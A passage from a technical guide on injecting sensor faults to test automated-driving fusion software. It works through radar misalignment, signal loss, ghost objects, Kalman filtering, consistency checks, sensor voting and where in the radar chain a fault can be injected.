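A collision or an ageing mounting bracket can misalign a radar, according to Burza (2025), whose dissertation deals with algorithms that correct this while the car is in use. If the radar is turned 1° horizontally, an object 100 m away appears 1.75 m to the side (100 × tan 1°), which is half the width of a 3.5 m lane. A car in the middle of the neighbouring lane then appears on the lane marking, and at a slightly larger angle it appears in the automated car's own lane. The same error can make the real lead car appear to be outside the lane. At 60 m, both happen at about 1.7°.

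This suggests steps of half a degree or less around 1° to 2°. The toolkit can't make steps that small, because it shifts whole rows of the radar picture and the scanner's rows are 0.9° apart. In a rare experiment on real hardware, Mallick, Yim and colleagues (2026, *Rad-R*) mounted a 77 GHz radar on a car and turned it by larger angles, 5° and 10°. At 60 m, a 5° turn produces an error of more than 5 m, or one and a half lanes. They found the misalignment almost invisible in the usual plot of distance against speed, since turning the radar changes neither.

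Burza notes that vertical misalignment can instead affect the radar's range, its detection quality and its estimate of whether the car can drive over or under an object. The radar might then classify an overhead sign as an obstacle.

### Weak echoes

Suppose a quarter of the antenna elements fail. The toolkit calculates the loss as −20 log₁₀(1 − *f*) decibels, where *f* is the share of failed elements, which gives 2.5 dB for a quarter. The echo keeps 56% of its power. The radar equation shows what this does to the range:

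*P*ᵣ = *P*ₜ*G*ₜ*G*ᵣ*λ*²*σ* / ((4π)³*R*⁴)

Here *P*ᵣ is the received power, *P*ₜ is the transmitted power, *G*ₜ and *G*ᵣ are the gains of the two antennas, *λ* is the wavelength, *σ* measures how strongly the object reflects, and *R* is its distance. Because the received power falls as 1/*R*⁴, the maximum range shrinks only by the fourth root of the loss, to 87% of its original value. A radar that could just detect a car at 200 m can now detect it only up to 173 m.

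The calculation assumes that the object, the noise and the detection threshold stay the same, that nothing else absorbs the signal and that the total loss is 2.5 dB. If the failed receiving elements also stop adding noise, the signal-to-noise ratio falls by only about 1.25 dB and the range is 186 m. If a quarter of the transmitting elements and a quarter of the receiving elements fail and the noise is unchanged, the loss is 5 dB and the range is 150 m. The formula also leaves out errors in direction. When Mallick and colleagues covered 6 and then 10 of their radar's 16 receiving channels with copper foil, the main peak remained recognisable, but there were changes in the weaker peaks around it, which can be mistaken for objects.

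None of these losses would hide the lead car in the example. If the radar can just detect a car at 200 m, its echo at 60 m is 21 dB stronger than necessary, and by the toolkit's formula 91% of the elements would have to fail before the radar stopped detecting it. A stationary car must be detected from farther away, because the automated car needs 129 m to stop from 30 m/s with a response time of 0.55 s and braking at 4 m/s². A loss of 7.6 dB reduces the radar's range to that distance. Testing losses just below and above 7.6 dB and 21 dB is therefore more informative than testing four evenly spaced levels.

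Rain adds to the loss in proportion to distance. The toolkit uses a standard formula from the International Telecommunication Union, *kR*^*α*, in which *R* is now the rainfall in millimetres per hour and *k* and *α* depend on the frequency and polarisation of the signal. If heavy rain absorbs 20 dB per kilometre, the signal loses 2.4 dB over the 120 m round trip to the lead car and 8 dB over the 400 m round trip to a car at the edge of the range.

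A blocked cover can weaken a radar's signal, and damp dust clings to the cover better than water alone. Mallick and colleagues imitated blockage with plastic sheets over 30% and 60% of the cover, which weakened the echoes and raised the noise. They determined the severity by measuring how far the echo from a reference reflector dropped. Testers could copy this method, because the loss in decibels is a better measure of the effect than the share of the cover that is blocked. However, the radar was set to a maximum range of 15 m, so the recordings do not show how blockage affects the echo from a car at 60 m.

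The toolkit models dirt as a sector of weak echoes, which suits a rotating scanner. On a fixed radar with a small antenna, a patch of mud would probably weaken the whole view. The toolkit also places the sector at random, so it may miss the lead car. For their paper's illustration, Possenti and colleagues picked the one of 100 patterns that had the largest effect. Before counting a run as passed, the tester has to check that the fault affected the sensor's view of the relevant object.

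### False objects and missing ones

Interference from other radars can produce false objects or add enough noise to hide a weak echo. Firmware normally suppresses this interference, and the toolkit has one routine for the interference and another for failed suppression. Noise can also come from the radar itself. Brühl and colleagues cite work in which noise from an unsteady oscillator, the component that generates the radio wave, hid a pedestrian.

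For ghost objects, the toolkit copies each strong echo to twice its true distance, as if the signal had made the trip twice. The lead car at 60 m gets a ghost at 120 m, beyond the real car, where it is unlikely to affect the cruise control. A more useful test places the ghost in the lane at 30 m and varies the number of frames it lasts, to find how many it takes to make the car brake. Hard braking for a ghost may cause a rear-end collision, so the criterion for these runs should limit unnecessary deceleration as well as the gap to the car ahead.

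A radar's software can wrongly filter out an echo that the radar received, perhaps because someone set a threshold too high or excluded the wrong region. A tester can simulate this by removing only the lead car from the radar data and keeping the crash barriers and the cars in other lanes. This is a harder test than an empty list because the remaining detections look healthy.

### How long the fault lasts

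ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* distinguishes permanent, intermittent and transient faults. A permanent fault, such as a dead amplifier, stays until somebody repairs it. An intermittent fault, such as a loose connector, comes and goes. A transient fault, such as a burst of interference, happens once and disappears.

Checks that catch permanent faults can miss intermittent ones. The software in the example declares the radar silent after three missing messages in a row. If a loose connector drops two of every three messages, the count never reaches three, and the fusion algorithm keeps running indefinitely on a third of the radar data. The toolkit cannot reproduce this pattern because the research scanner's frames are 0.25 s apart. The tester would have to inject it into the car's own message stream.

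For intermittent faults, it is worth varying both the length of the bursts and the pauses between them. A car that starts a transition demand, cancels it when the radar recovers and starts another a few seconds later may confuse its driver more than a car whose radar stays dead. Gradual faults need to ramp up slowly, an option the toolkit offers for ageing amplifiers, antenna failures and thermal drift. A simple check that looks only for sudden jumps would miss a radar that drifts by 1° over several months.

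The severity of each injected fault also needs to be chosen carefully. Mallick and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise faults in raw radar data and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect. Networks tested on later parts of the recordings they had trained on scored above 0.98. When the researchers trained networks on one severity of each fault and tested them on the other, the best scored 0.66. Similarly, showing that a car copes with a 30% blockage does not show that it copes with a 60% blockage. The car may even detect the severe blockage but miss the mild one.

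### One cause, several sensors

A common-cause fault affects several sensors at once. Wet snow can cover the radar and the camera, a failed power supply can switch off both, and a knock to the bumper can misalign every sensor behind it.

How often two sensors fail together depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. In an invented example, the radar and the camera each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If one radar failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the camera, both fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often.

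Some common causes also leave the sensors in agreement. If a shared clock makes the radar and camera data half a second late, both sensors place the stationary obstacle 15 m too far away, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Possenti and colleagues warn of calibration faults in which each sensor still appears healthy, and of software faults that corrupt the data before fusion.

Their toolkit treats the camera, lidar and radar streams separately. To test wet snow, the tester has to write a plan for each stream. The plans need the same start and end times in seconds, because the camera delivers 10 frames a second and the radar four. The severities should differ plausibly, since snow that weakens a radar's echoes may blind a camera completely. The list of faults should include at least a shared power loss, a shared time error and one weather condition that affects both sensors.

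### Ranking the faults

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a common way to prioritize faults. Engineers list the ways each component can fail, with the causes and effects of each failure. They then rate each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, traditionally from 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings. Murtala and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Wileman and Perinpanayagam that used an extended version of FMEA to find the high-risk components of radar systems. The ratings below are invented for the example car.

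| Fault | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment of 1° | 7 | 4 | 7 | 196 |
| Snow on the cover | 6 | 7 | 4 | 168 |
| Distance 20 m too long | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Frames 0.5 s old | 6 | 3 | 5 | 90 |
| No messages | 8 | 3 | 1 | 24 |

The product of the ratings is a rough guide. Two faults here score 90, although one is much more likely to kill someone, and a severity of 6 does not mean twice the harm of a 3. A sensible rule is to test every fault with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its product. The missing messages are also worth testing despite their low score, because their detection rating of 1 is right only if the timer works. Detection ratings are guesses until somebody injects the fault and measures how long the car takes to detect it.

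Likelihood means something different for design faults. Deexith and Misra, in a guide to functional safety for Texas Instruments' radar chips, distinguish systematic from random failures. An amplifier wearing out is a random failure, which may happen in one car and not in another. A firmware error is systematic because every car with that version has it, so its likelihood is the likelihood of the situation that triggers it.

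### What is known about failure rates

The likelihood column is the hardest to fill in. Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving*, searched public sources for failure rates and found that most manufacturers do not publish their test data. One widely available list takes its failure probability for radar from a 1954 publication, which long predates 77 GHz radar chips. The list's values for lidar and cameras are labelled arbitrary in their original source. A later study converted these probabilities into hourly rates by assuming they covered ten years.

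Richter and colleagues estimated how often sensors fail using reports from California, where companies must report each time a test vehicle leaves automated mode because of a problem. The 2021 reports cover 6.59 million km. They attributed 1,229 of these events to perception, 708 of them to object detection and only one to "sensor failure", from which they derived a rate of about three failures per million hours. That rate implies about 330,000 hours of driving at an average speed of 20 km/h.

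The rate is based on a single event, so by the usual statistics for rare events, the true value could be 40 times lower or more than five times higher. The category does not identify which sensor failed. Six camera problems and 53 hardware issues are listed under other headings, and some of these may have been sensor faults. Faults that the software tolerated do not appear. The vehicles were test cars, which were presumably better maintained than a ten-year-old family car.

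Vehicle age probably matters when choosing which faults to inject. Richter and colleagues analysed German inspection data and found that the rate of steering defects was about 14 times higher in cars over nine years old than in cars under three. The inspections don't record radar separately, so we can't tell from them whether radar ages in the same way.

This uncertainty is enough to change the ranking above. If the likelihood of the 20 m distance error could be anything from 1 to 5, its product lies between 45 and 225, so it could rank as low as second to last or as high as first. Until manufacturers publish fault rates from cars in service, it is safer to choose faults by severity and difficulty of detection.

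## How fusion algorithms respond to a bad input

Whether an injected fault affects braking depends on how the fusion algorithm handles the bad data. With object-level fusion, a tester can often calculate the expected result from the error assumed for each sensor in the software. A different result suggests a mistake in the test or the software. With feature-level fusion, a tester can make only rough predictions, because a trained network has no formula for calculating the result from assumed sensor errors.

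In the calculations below, the lead car is 40 m ahead. The camera correctly reports 40 m and the radar wrongly reports 60 m. As before, the software assumes an error of 0.5 m for the radar and 4 m for the camera.

### Weighting two distances

The simplest way to fuse two distances is a weighted average. If *x*₁ is the radar's distance, *x*₂ the camera's and *w* the camera's weight, the fused distance is

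*y* = (1 − *w*)*x*₁ + *wx*₂

Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, derive the best weight by minimising the variance of the result. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it is *σ*₁² = 0.25 m² for the radar and *σ*₂² = 16 m² for the camera. If the two errors are uncorrelated, the fused distance has a variance of

(1 − *w*)²*σ*₁² + *w*²*σ*₂²

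This is smallest where its derivative, −2(1 − *w*)*σ*₁² + 2*wσ*₂², equals zero, which gives

*w* = *σ*₁² / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)

Each sensor's weight is therefore inversely proportional to its variance. The camera gets 0.25/16.25, or 1.5%, and the radar gets 98.5%. The fused distance is 59.7 m, so the camera's correct reading moves the result only 0.3 m from the radar's false one.

The variance of the fused distance is 1/(1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²), which gives a stated error of just under 0.5 m. This formula does not include the measured distances, so the stated error is the same whether the sensors agree or are 20 m apart. The planner therefore receives a distance that is wrong by 19.7 m with a stated error of just under 0.5 m.

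As Pei and colleagues point out, the usual formulation assumes that the sensors have no systematic error, and an injected bias violates that assumption. Averaging more radar readings does not remove the bias, because they all contain it. A larger stated error would reduce the bias's effect by lowering the radar's weight. For example, if the radar marked its data as doubtful and the software raised the assumed error to 20 m, the radar's weight would fall to 4% and the fused distance would be 40.8 m. Testers should therefore log the stated errors along with the distances.

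### Adding predictions: the Kalman filter

Fusion software usually also uses what it knows from earlier readings. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán invented in 1960, keeps a running estimate and its variance, and repeats two steps. In the prediction step, it calculates the current distance from the previous distance and closing speed. It also adds some variance, because the lead car may have braked or accelerated in the meantime. In the update step, it combines the prediction with the new measurement. *State Estimation* (2026), a tutorial, describes this update as a weighted average of two estimates, so the formula above still applies. For a prediction *p* with variance *P* and a measurement *z* with variance *M*:

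*K* = *P* / (*P* + *M*)

new estimate = *p* + *K*(*z* − *p*)

new variance = (1 − *K*)*P*

The Kalman gain, *K*, is how far the estimate moves towards the measurement, as a fraction of the difference between them. A full filter tracks distance and speed together and uses matrices instead of single variances, but works the same way.

If the prediction has an error of 0.3 m, the gain is 0.26 for a radar reading and 0.006 for a camera reading. If the radar jumps from a correct 60 m to 80 m, the first false message moves the estimate by 5.3 m. At 20 messages a second, the estimate is about 19 m too long after half a second. Each camera image pulls it back by 0.1 m at most.

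### Checking for a conflict

A consistency check can keep such a reading out of the estimate. The software squares the difference between measurement and prediction and divides it by the variance that the difference should have:

(*z* − *p*)² / (*P* + *M*)

If both are healthy and their noise is normally distributed, 95% of the results are below 3.84 (1.96 squared). The jump to 80 m gives 1,176, so the software can safely reject that reading.

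The same formula can compare two sensors directly. For a radar reading of 60 m and a camera reading of 40 m, the result is 20²/(0.25 + 16) = 24.6, far above the threshold. A radar bias of 5 m gives only 1.5, so it passes the check and shifts the fused distance by 4.9 m.

A bias that passes the check is dangerous if it uses up the margin between the gap the car keeps and the gap it needs to avoid a collision. If two cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the lead car brakes at 6 m/s², a following car that brakes at 4 m/s² after a delay of 0.55 s needs a gap of 54 m. If its cruise control holds a fused distance of 60 m, a radar bias of just over 6 m uses up the whole margin. The check is more likely than not to miss any bias below 7.9 m. Biases between 6 and 8 m are therefore the most informative to inject in this example, because they are large enough to cause a collision and small enough to pass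 the check.

Lowering the threshold would catch smaller biases but cause more false alarms. Even at 3.84, healthy sensors fail one comparison in 20, which is one per second if the software compares them 20 times a second. If the software reports a conflict only after five failures in a row, and the noise is independent, healthy sensors cause a false alarm about once in 47 hours. Under this rule, the software detects a 20 m bias in about a quarter of a second but takes a minute and a half, on average, to detect a 5 m bias.

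In practice the camera's errors are correlated from one image to the next. If the car ahead is 10% wider than the software assumes, the camera places it at about 55 m instead of 60 m in every image. A fault check that averages over many images would then wrongly flag the radar as faulty.

The outcome also depends on how quickly the fault develops. After a sudden jump, the prediction agrees with the camera, and the software rejects the radar. If the radar's error instead grows by half a metre per second, each message differs from the prediction by only about 0.1 m, so the track follows the radar. After 40 s, the system reports a gap of 60 m when the true gap has shrunk to 40 m. The correct camera readings now fail the check against the track, with a value of about 25, so software that discards every failed reading would reject the working camera. A tester should inject the same 20 m error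 both suddenly and gradually, since the results can be opposite.

### Why a third source helps

The value of 24.6 shows that the radar and the camera disagree, but it would be the same if the camera were the faulty sensor. Software that relies only on the assumed noise would wrongly identify the camera as faulty, because a 20 m error is 5 standard deviations for the camera and 40 for the radar.

The software can use another source of information to decide which sensor is wrong, such as a lidar, a second radar, the track's own history or a fault message from the radar's self-diagnosis. Suppose a lidar with an error of 0.5 m also reports 40 m. Its reading matches the camera's but not the radar's, so the radar is probably wrong. The software must then exclude the radar. If it included all three sensors in the weighted average, the fused distance would be 49.9 m, which none of them measured.

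*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) presents an algorithm that returns a range guaranteed to contain the true value, provided that all *n* sensors measure the same quantity at the same time and at most *f* of them are wrong. Each sensor reports an interval instead of a single value, and a correct sensor's interval always contains the true value. The true value must therefore lie in at least *n* − *f* of the intervals. The algorithm finds the smallest and largest values that meet this condition and returns the range between them.

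An interval of three standard deviations on either side of each reading runs from 58.5 to 61.5 m for the faulty radar, 28 to 52 m for the camera and 38.5 to 41.5 m for the lidar. If at most one sensor is wrong, the true distance lies in at least two of these intervals, so the result is 38.5 to 41.5 m. The radar's interval does not overlap this range, so the radar must be faulty. Without the lidar, the true distance need only lie in one of the two remaining intervals, and the result is 28 to 61.5 m. That range contains the true distance but is too wide to be much use.

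The number of sensors needed depends on how they can fail:

| One faulty sensor that | Sensors needed |
|---|---|
| fails in a way the software can detect, such as silence | 2 |
| reports a wrong interval of acceptable width | 3 |
| reports a wrong interval of any width | 4 |

With enough sensors, the result is no wider than one of the input intervals. With three sensors, that interval can be the widest one, so a faulty sensor that reports an extremely wide interval can make the result useless. Adding a fourth sensor prevents this. For intermittent faults, Marzullo also requires that no more than *f* different sensors fail in the time it takes to read them all.

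With three sensors, it is not always possible to tell which one is faulty. Suppose the true distance is 55 m, the radar reports 60 m, and the lidar and camera are correct. The camera's interval, 43 to 67 m, overlaps both the lidar's (53.5 to 56.5 m) and the radar's (58.5 to 61.5 m), so the algorithm returns 53.5 to 61.5 m. Either the lidar or the radar must be wrong, but the camera is too coarse to show which. Marzullo describes the same kind of case.

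The planner can still use the range safely if it brakes whenever any distance in the range would require braking. Marzullo suggests a similar rule for a pressure vessel, whose relief valve should open if any pressure in the interval is too high, even if this means it sometimes opens unnecessarily. In the example, the car would act as if the gap were 53.5 m, or 43 m if it had only the radar and the camera.

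Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used proof-checking software to confirm that the interval always contains the true value under these assumptions. Rushby generally prefers a later variant by Schmid and Schossmaier, because small changes in the readings cause only small changes in its result, whereas the result of Marzullo's version can jump. If the radar's bias in the last example grows until its interval no longer touches the camera's, the upper end of the result drops from 67 m to 56.5 m between two messages. A planner could react abruptly to this drop, even though the fusion has just become more accurate.

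*A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) uses single values instead of intervals and assumes that an attacker has corrupted up to *q* of *N* distance measurements. The framework compares the measurements within every group of *N* − *q* sensors and requires *N* to be greater than 2*q*, so tolerating one bad reading again takes at least three sensors.

### Where voting fails

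These methods are forms of voting, and they fail if more sensors are wrong than the design assumes. If a second radar with the same firmware replaced the lidar, and a firmware error added 20 m to both radars' readings, both would report 60 m and the vote would exclude the camera, the only correct sensor.

Weather can have a similar effect. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) lists heavy gusts of rain, a low sun and weakly reflecting objects as causes of errors that persist over several measurements. A low sun can blind two cameras at the same time. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) likewise finds that arguments from redundancy work best when the subsystems' errors are statistically independent.

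A vote should also count only the sensors that are in a position to detect the object. A car cutting in from the side may be visible to a wide-angle camera before it enters the radar's beam. If the software counts the radar's empty list as evidence against the car, it will react too late. Faults can cause the same problem by reducing the area a sensor covers. If water on the cover reduces the radar's range to 50 m but the software is still set for 200 m, it will wrongly count the radar's vote against every car between those distances.

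Some objects are hard for most of the sensors to detect even when all of them are working, and a majority vote would reject an object that only one sensor detects. Wood is nearly transparent to radar, so the camera may be the only sensor to detect a wooden pallet on the road. At night, the radar may be the only one to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes.

Before any vote, the software has to decide which readings belong to the same object. A conflict of 24.6 may lead it to treat the camera's 40 m reading and the radar's 60 m reading as two different cars. *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026) shows this effect with position reports that cars send each other by radio. Satellite positioning errors in those reports led the receiving car to detect, on average, one more vehicle than with error-free data. Detecting two cars is not necessarily more dangerous than placing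 one car at the wrong distance. A cruise control that follows the nearer car will keep the correct distance, but only if the software accepts an object that a single sensor has detected.

### What happens when the radar goes silent

When measurements stop, a Kalman filter can continue with the prediction step alone, which engineers call coasting. It uses a motion model to project the lead car's movement forward from the last estimate, and the uncertainty grows with every step.

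Suppose the track starts with an error of 0.5 m in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed, and the software allows for an unknown acceleration of 2 m/s² (one standard deviation). After *t* seconds without any measurements, the error in distance is

√(0.5² + (0.5*t*)² + *t*⁴)

This gives 1.2 m after one second, 4.2 m after two and 9.1 m after three. After two seconds, a coasting track is no better than a single camera image.

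If the camera still works, the growing uncertainty helps, because it raises the camera's weight. A camera reading gets 1.5% of the weight when the prediction's error is 0.5 m, and 50% when it is 4 m. The filter therefore adapts to a silent sensor without detecting the fault. It does not adapt this way to a biased sensor, because the biased readings keep arriving with a small stated error and keep the track's uncertainty low.

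Without usable camera data, coasting can hide an emergency. If the lead car starts braking at 6 m/s² just as the radar stops returning data, the true gap after two seconds is 48 m, but the coasting track still shows 60 m. If the following car brakes equally hard, two seconds is the longest it can wait before braking and still avoid a collision.

Coasting also weakens the consistency check. Suppose the radar's distance readings jump by 20 m, the software rejects them, and no camera data are available. The check becomes more tolerant as the track's uncertainty grows, and after about 3.2 s it accepts the false distance. A test that ends after 2 s would miss this and record a successful rejection.

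The software eventually deletes a coasting track, for instance when its error exceeds 5 m, which takes 2.2 s here. Deletion prevents the car from reacting to an object that may have left, but it can also make a failed sensor look like an empty road, so that the cruise control returns to its set speed. The software therefore needs to distinguish "no object" from "no data". A tester can check this by setting the cruising speed above the lead car's speed. If the car accelerates when the track disappears, the software has treated missing data as an empty road.

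### One sensor or two before braking

Because a sensor can also miss an object or report a false one, the designer has to decide how many sensors must report an obstacle before the car brakes. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), a German paper on proving the reliability of perception, analyses this as a *k*-out-of-*n* rule. If *k* of *n* sensors must confirm an object, the system accepts a false object only when at least *k* sensors report it, and it misses a real object when at least *n* − *k* + 1 sensors fail to detect it.

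Suppose a radar and a camera each miss one real obstacle in 1,000 and report a false one once in 1,000 hours, independently of each other. If either sensor can trigger braking, the car misses one obstacle in a million but brakes for a false one about every 500 hours. If both have to agree, the car brakes for a false one only once in several billion hours but misses one obstacle in 500, which is 2,000 times as many.

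A fault in the radar affects the two rules very differently:

| Radar fault | Either sensor can trigger braking | Both sensors must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The camera decides alone and misses one obstacle in 1,000 | The car never brakes |
| Ghost object in the lane | The car brakes for the ghost | The car ignores the ghost |
| Lead car wrongly filtered out | The camera decides alone | The car does not brake for the lead car |
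| Distance 20 m too long, readings not matched | The car reacts to the nearer object | Neither object has confirmation, so the car may not brake |

A car that requires its sensors to agree before it accepts an object has to change that rule as soon as it detects that one sensor is missing. The most important faults to inject into such a car are a sensor that sends no data and real objects filtered out of a sensor's output. For a car that accepts an object reported by a single sensor, ghost objects (reported objects that don't exist) matter more.

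Requiring detections to persist over time partly solves this problem. Berk and colleagues explain that functions such as adaptive cruise control react only to information that is consistent over several measurement cycles. A ghost that lasts for one frame therefore has no effect. Requiring three consecutive radar frames takes 0.15 s, which counts toward the same 0.75 or 2 s as every other delay. A designer could also let one sensor trigger gentle braking and require two for an emergency stop, but the initial braking might then be too weak in a real emergency.

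With a third sensor and a two-out-of-three rule, either kind of mistake requires two sensors to err at once. Berk and colleagues apply this rule to a hypothetical target of one dangerous perception error in a billion hours. Proving that target directly would take about two billion hours of error-free driving. If the sensors' errors are independent, each sensor is allowed about 1.5 errors per 1,000 hours, which a developer can check in roughly 1,000 hours. Each sensor has to meet the original target if the errors are completely dependent. Berk and colleagues expect only weak dependence between radar, camera and lidar because they work on different physical principles, but call for more research on this. Their calculation does not model mistakes in the fusion itself, such as matching a detection to the wrong track.

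If one of the three sensors is lost and the software still requires two confirmations, an error in either remaining sensor is enough to miss an object. Based on the same numbers, that happens about three times per 1,000 hours, three million times as often as the target allows. However, the probability of such a miss during the 17.5 s of a handover and stop is only about one in 70,000.

### Networks that fuse features

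A neural network that fuses features has no separate distances to compare and no explicit voting rule. In a simplified example of how it can fail, the network adds a camera score and a radar score for each place on the road and reports a car if the sum exceeds 1. A real car typically scores 0.8 from the camera and 0.9 from the radar, so the sum is 1.7 and the network reports it. If the radar fails and its score becomes 0, the sum is 0.8 and the network misses the car, which a camera-only network with a threshold of 0.5 would have found.

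The zero is harmful because, in the training data, a low radar score meant that a working radar had detected nothing. The network therefore treats a missing measurement as evidence of an empty road. Software that replaces a sensor's missing data with zeros can perform worse than software that leaves the sensor out, unless the training included such zeros.

Mohan (2026), in *Perception Beyond the Visible*, describes a related failure in networks that label every point of a scene using a camera and a lidar. These networks can perform worse when they fuse a corrupted sensor with a sound one than when they use the sound sensor alone. This supports the general point but doesn't test the example above, because Mohan's work concerns corrupted data rather than zeros and uses lidar rather than radar. The network designs described below also use lidar.

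One remedy is to remove sensor data at random during training. The network CMT, for example, trains with some of its camera input masked. In the simplified example, the network would train on many frames in which the radar data are all zero and the car is still there, and could learn to rely on the camera in those frames. This prepares the network only for the kinds of loss included in training, so training with missing radar data does not prepare it for a radar that reports every car 20 m too far away.

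*ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) adds a module to an existing network without retraining the network. The module stores the features from the last six frames and uses them to predict the features of a missing sensor. It also estimates how uncertain each part of the prediction is and gives uncertain parts less weight when combining the sensors. This approach resembles a coasting Kalman filter and has a similar weakness. If the sensor's data stays missing, the module stores its own predictions as history, so errors can build up. The published tests dropped each sensor's data at random moments, which is easier to compensate for than a permanent radar failure.

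Reliability weighting applies the same idea to sensors that still deliver data. Mohan's version estimates the uncertainty of the camera's features and reduces their influence when they seem unreliable. Under sensor failures it lost 1.2 percentage points, compared with about 5 for an established method. It works like inverse-variance fusion with a stated error that changes from moment to moment. However, it can only estimate uncertainty from signs visible in the data, such as blur in an image. A radar frame that places everything 5 m too far away may look normal, so reliability weighting would probably miss that fault, just as the consistency check did.

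A network can also switch between sensors instead of weighting them. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes a detector with three branches, one for the camera, one for the lidar and one for both together. A component called a router estimates general conditions, such as weather and light, examines the data around each possible object, and selects one branch for that object. In the same frame, the network might locate a nearby car with the lidar and a distant pedestrian with the camera.

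During training, the researchers degraded or removed one sensor and taught the router to choose the branch for the other sensor. They trained the branches before the router, partly to keep the router from always picking the same branch. If the router chooses correctly, the bad sensor does not directly affect that object's estimated position, but if it chooses wrongly, the network may rely on the bad sensor alone.

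For a feature-level network, the tester should inject a missing input, an all-zero input and a plausible but shifted input as separate faults. If the developer can provide the network's weights or branch choices for each frame, the tester can see whether the network stopped using the bad sensor or still used it and happened to produce a correct output.

### Estimating error rates without ground truth

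The braking calculations above depend on how often each sensor misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. Measuring these error rates normally requires ground truth, a reliable record of what was on the road, which takes expensive reference sensors and manual labelling. In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) examine whether redundant sensors can make ground truth unnecessary.

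A sensor's detection rate can be estimated from how often it agrees with the other sensors. For example, a camera, a radar and a lidar might all cover the same area of road. The radar and lidar both report an object there on 1,000 occasions, and the camera reports it on 950 of them. If the sensors' errors are independent and false detections are rare, the camera detects about 95% of objects.

The full method treats the true state of the road as unknown. At each moment, every sensor reports either an object or nothing, so *n* sensors can produce 2ⁿ patterns. A statistical model calculates how often each pattern should occur for given detection and false alarm probabilities. Bayesian inference then finds the probabilities that fit the observed patterns.

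Two sensors are again too few. Each sensor has two unknown probabilities, and the probability that an object is present is also unknown, so two sensors have five unknowns. Their four patterns provide only three independent frequencies, since the four frequencies must add up to 100%. Three sensors have seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies, which is just enough if their errors are independent. Five sensors provide 31 frequencies for 11 unknowns, which is enough to estimate some of the dependence as well.

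Berk and colleagues acknowledge that the method estimates error rates correctly only if it adequately models the dependence between sensors. If spray hides the same car from all the sensors, the method counts the road as empty because the sensors agree, and so overestimates their detection rates.

Tests on real data have had mixed results. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) applied the method to five sensors with overlapping views and compared its estimates with ground truth from a high-resolution lidar and human labelling. The estimates were of the right order of magnitude but did not match exactly. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023), by Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, used data from the robotaxi company Waymo. Some parameter settings gave close estimates,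 but the results were not robust to changes in the settings.

An error rate known only to within a factor of ten is still more useful than a guess. The method could use data from ordinary cars in service, which would partly make up for the lack of published failure rates. It does not distinguish broken sensors from wet ones. It also records only whether an object is present in an area, so a radar that places every car 5 m too far away could still count as correct.

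## Choosing where to inject the fault

*A Virtual Testing Framework for Real-Time Validation of Automotive Software Systems* lists the type, location and timing of the fault as the three settings for a fault-injection test. The location determines which parts of the car the test covers. For example, a false distance of 80 m can enter at the radar's antenna, in its processor, on the cable to the fusion computer or in the fusion software's memory. The fusion algorithm may receive the same number each time, but the parts before the injection point keep working normally, so the test cannot show whether they would have caught the fault.

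### At the antenna

A radar target simulator is a device that stands in front of the radar, typically 0.5 to 1 m away, and answers its signal with an altered copy. Hudec and Adler (2020), in *On the Testing of Advanced Automotive Radar Sensors*, describe how it works. Delaying the signal sets the apparent distance, shifting its frequency sets the closing speed, and amplifying or weakening it sets how strongly the object seems to reflect. The delay for a distance *R* is

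*τ* = 2*R* / *c*

where *c* is the speed of light. An extra 0.13 microseconds therefore moves the lead car from 60 m to 80 m.

A target simulator, which sends false echoes to the radar, tests the whole chain from the antenna to the brakes except the radar's detection of its own defects, because the radar is working correctly. Testers can therefore use it to simulate ghost objects, vanishing objects and weak echoes. For example, a tester could weaken the lead car's echo by just over 21 dB to see what happens when it drops below the detection threshold.

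Commercial radar target simulators cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each and produce fewer than ten targets, according to *Radar Target Simulation for Vehicle-in-the-Loop Testing* (Diewald, Kurz and colleagues, 2021). Modern radars register a single car as many separate reflections, so ten targets can realistically represent very few cars. Work on simulating multiple targets continues. *Multi-feed Plane Wave Generator for Compact OTA Multi-Target Emulation* (2026), for instance, concerns joint control of their angle, delay and Doppler shift.

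Digital simulators also cannot show anything closer than about 20 to 30 m, because converting the signal takes time. If the lead car brakes at 6 m/s² and the example car starts braking 0.55 s later at 4 m/s², the example car stops 6 m behind the lead car, so the simulator would be unable to show the end of the manoeuvre. Analogue simulators work at close range but offer few targets and only coarse steps in distance.

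Physical blocking is much cheaper. A plastic sheet or a layer of mud also tests the radar's cover and blockage detection, which a target simulator alone does not. However, somebody has to fit the sheet while the car is stationary, so a sudden blockage at 30 m/s is hard to produce.

### Inside the radar

The next injection point is the raw signal, after the receiver has digitised the echo and before the processor searches it for peaks. Adding noise here tests the detection threshold and the filters but bypasses the antenna and receiver. This can be done without a radar. In *Contributions to Unsupervised Online Misalignment Detection and Bumper Error Compensation*, researchers fed raw data from test drives into program code compiled for the sensor and reran the whole processing chain on a computer. The main drawback is that a carmaker may need the supplier's help to get access, because, as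 Hudec and Adler note, radar manufacturers rarely disclose their signal processing methods.

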